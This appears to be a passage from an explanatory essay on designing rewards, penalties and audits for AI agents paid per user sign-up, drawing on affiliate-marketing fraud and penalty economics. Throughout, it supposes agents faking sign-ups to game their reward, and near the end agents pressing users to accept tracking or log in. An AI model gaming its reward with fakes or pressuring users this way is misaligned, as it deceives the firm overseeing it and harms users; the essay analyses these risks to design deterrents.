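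Competition limits how long companies can delay paying affiliates, but payment times already varied widely in 2008. Amazon paid affiliates about 60 days after the end of each month, while LinkShare paid weekly. *Affiliate Marketing Abuses* (Edelman, 2012) proposes applying delays mainly to new or suspicious affiliates, which would leave most honest ones unaffected.

### An agent with no money

An AI agent has no bills to pay while it waits for a reward, so it doesn't need a bonus for waiting. But developers often use a discount factor, a number that makes later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.95 per day, a reward after 30 days counts for only 21% of its value, so the agent would learn to prefer quick sign-ups to lasting ones. The developer can avoid this by setting the factor to 1 for the waiting period.

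The extra time to detect cheating helps just as much with an AI agent. Forfeiting the reward is less certain to deter cheating, because the agent hasn't spent its own money and gets zero at worst. Many training methods compare each attempt's reward with the average, though, so a zero discourages cheating if honest attempts earn more. If honest attempts also usually earn zero, the agent learns little from losing the reward.

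Economists call people judgment-proof if they can't afford the penalty for what they did. Pommey's *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers* studies how to regulate firms made up of such people. An AI agent owns nothing, but a training penalty is only a number, so a developer can subtract 1,000 points as easily as ten. After training, this no longer works, but a firm can withhold payment from the company that supplied the agent, which has money and future sales to lose.

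### How many sign-ups must a firm check?

In the earlier cost inequality, a fake with a verified phone number and 30 days of simulated activity cost $1.50 and earned $10. If the penalty is L dollars for each fake caught, faking stops being profitable once the firm catches more than 8.5/(10 + L) of the fakes. Suppose an auditor charges $4 per check and recognises 80% of the fakes it checks (both figures are invented).

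| Penalty per fake | Share of fakes to catch | Checks per 1,000 sign-ups | Audit cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 85% | Impossible | – |
| $10 | 42.5% | 532 | $2,128 |
| $50 | 14.2% | 178 | $712 |
| $200 | 4.0% | 51 | $204 |
| $1,000 | 0.8% | 11 | $44 |

Without a penalty, an agent can still gain from fake sign-ups even if every sign-up is checked, because the auditor misses 20% of the fakes. With a $50 penalty, the audit costs about 7% of the $10,000 credited for 1,000 sign-ups. Atkinson (2024) gives the traditional rule that a fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection. By that rule, if a fake does $10 of harm and the firm catches one in 25, the fine should be $250.

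A very large penalty reduces audit costs but makes the reward much noisier, because auditors make mistakes. If they wrongly identify 2% of real users as fake, an honest agent with 1,000 sign-ups loses a little over $200 on average, whether the penalty is $50 or $1,000. With the $50 penalty, it loses $60 in credit and penalties for each of three or four mistakes. With the $1,000 penalty, it has about an 80% chance of losing nothing and a 20% chance of losing at least $1,010. The larger penalty saves $668 in audit costs, but training may punish an honest agent severely by chance.

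Clausen (2012) also shows in a theoretical model that deterring fabrication becomes more expensive as false results look more like real ones. If the auditor recognised only 40% of fakes instead of 80%, the firm would need twice as many checks.

### Users who don't answer

To complete 178 checks by phone when 40% of people answer, the auditor has to call 445 people. This assumes that fakes answer as often as real users, which is unlikely. If only 10% of fakes answer, the auditor can expose at most one in ten of the fakes it calls. With a $50 penalty, even calling every sign-up would then not make faking unprofitable.

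Treating silence as proof of a fake would be worse, since it would penalise the agent for 60% of its real users. The firm can instead compare the share of people who answer. If 20% of an agent's sign-ups are fake, that share falls from 40% to 34%. With 200 calls, chance alone often moves the share by three or four points, but with 1,000 calls a six-point fall would be fairly clear evidence of a problem. The firm could then investigate or reduce the agent's total credit without deciding which users are fake.

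### What users give up

These calls also take up users' time, which an agent's count doesn't include. Measuring retention is intrusive too, though less visibly, because the firm has to recognise the same person weeks later. Kuaishou's system uses each person's age, gender, location and viewing history, and Spotify's tracks a listener's history with individual podcasts. Both systems use this data to choose recommendations as well as to measure results, so a firm that only wants to measure retention needs much less data.

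For a paid subscription, the payment records already show who renewed. For a free product, the firm could record only whether each account was active on day 30 and delete the details of each visit. If it had 20,000 users, it could also track a random sample of 1,000 and estimate retention to within about three percentage points. Google's researchers measured changes in people's habits only for whole groups, although they still used cookies to keep each browser in the same group.

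Group results are enough to compare finished agents, but they are less useful for training. A single retention rate for 20,000 users doesn't show which of the agent's conversations led people to stay. Spotify's method worked with so little data partly because it linked each recommendation to what that listener did later. If a firm collects less data about each user, its agent will therefore learn more slowly.

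People who refuse tracking or delete their cookies can also look like people who left. An agent would then gain by pressing users to accept tracking, or by requiring everyone to log in, even if neither made anyone more likely to stay. To prevent this, the principal should decide what data to collect and exclude users it can't track from the retention rate, instead of counting them as lost.
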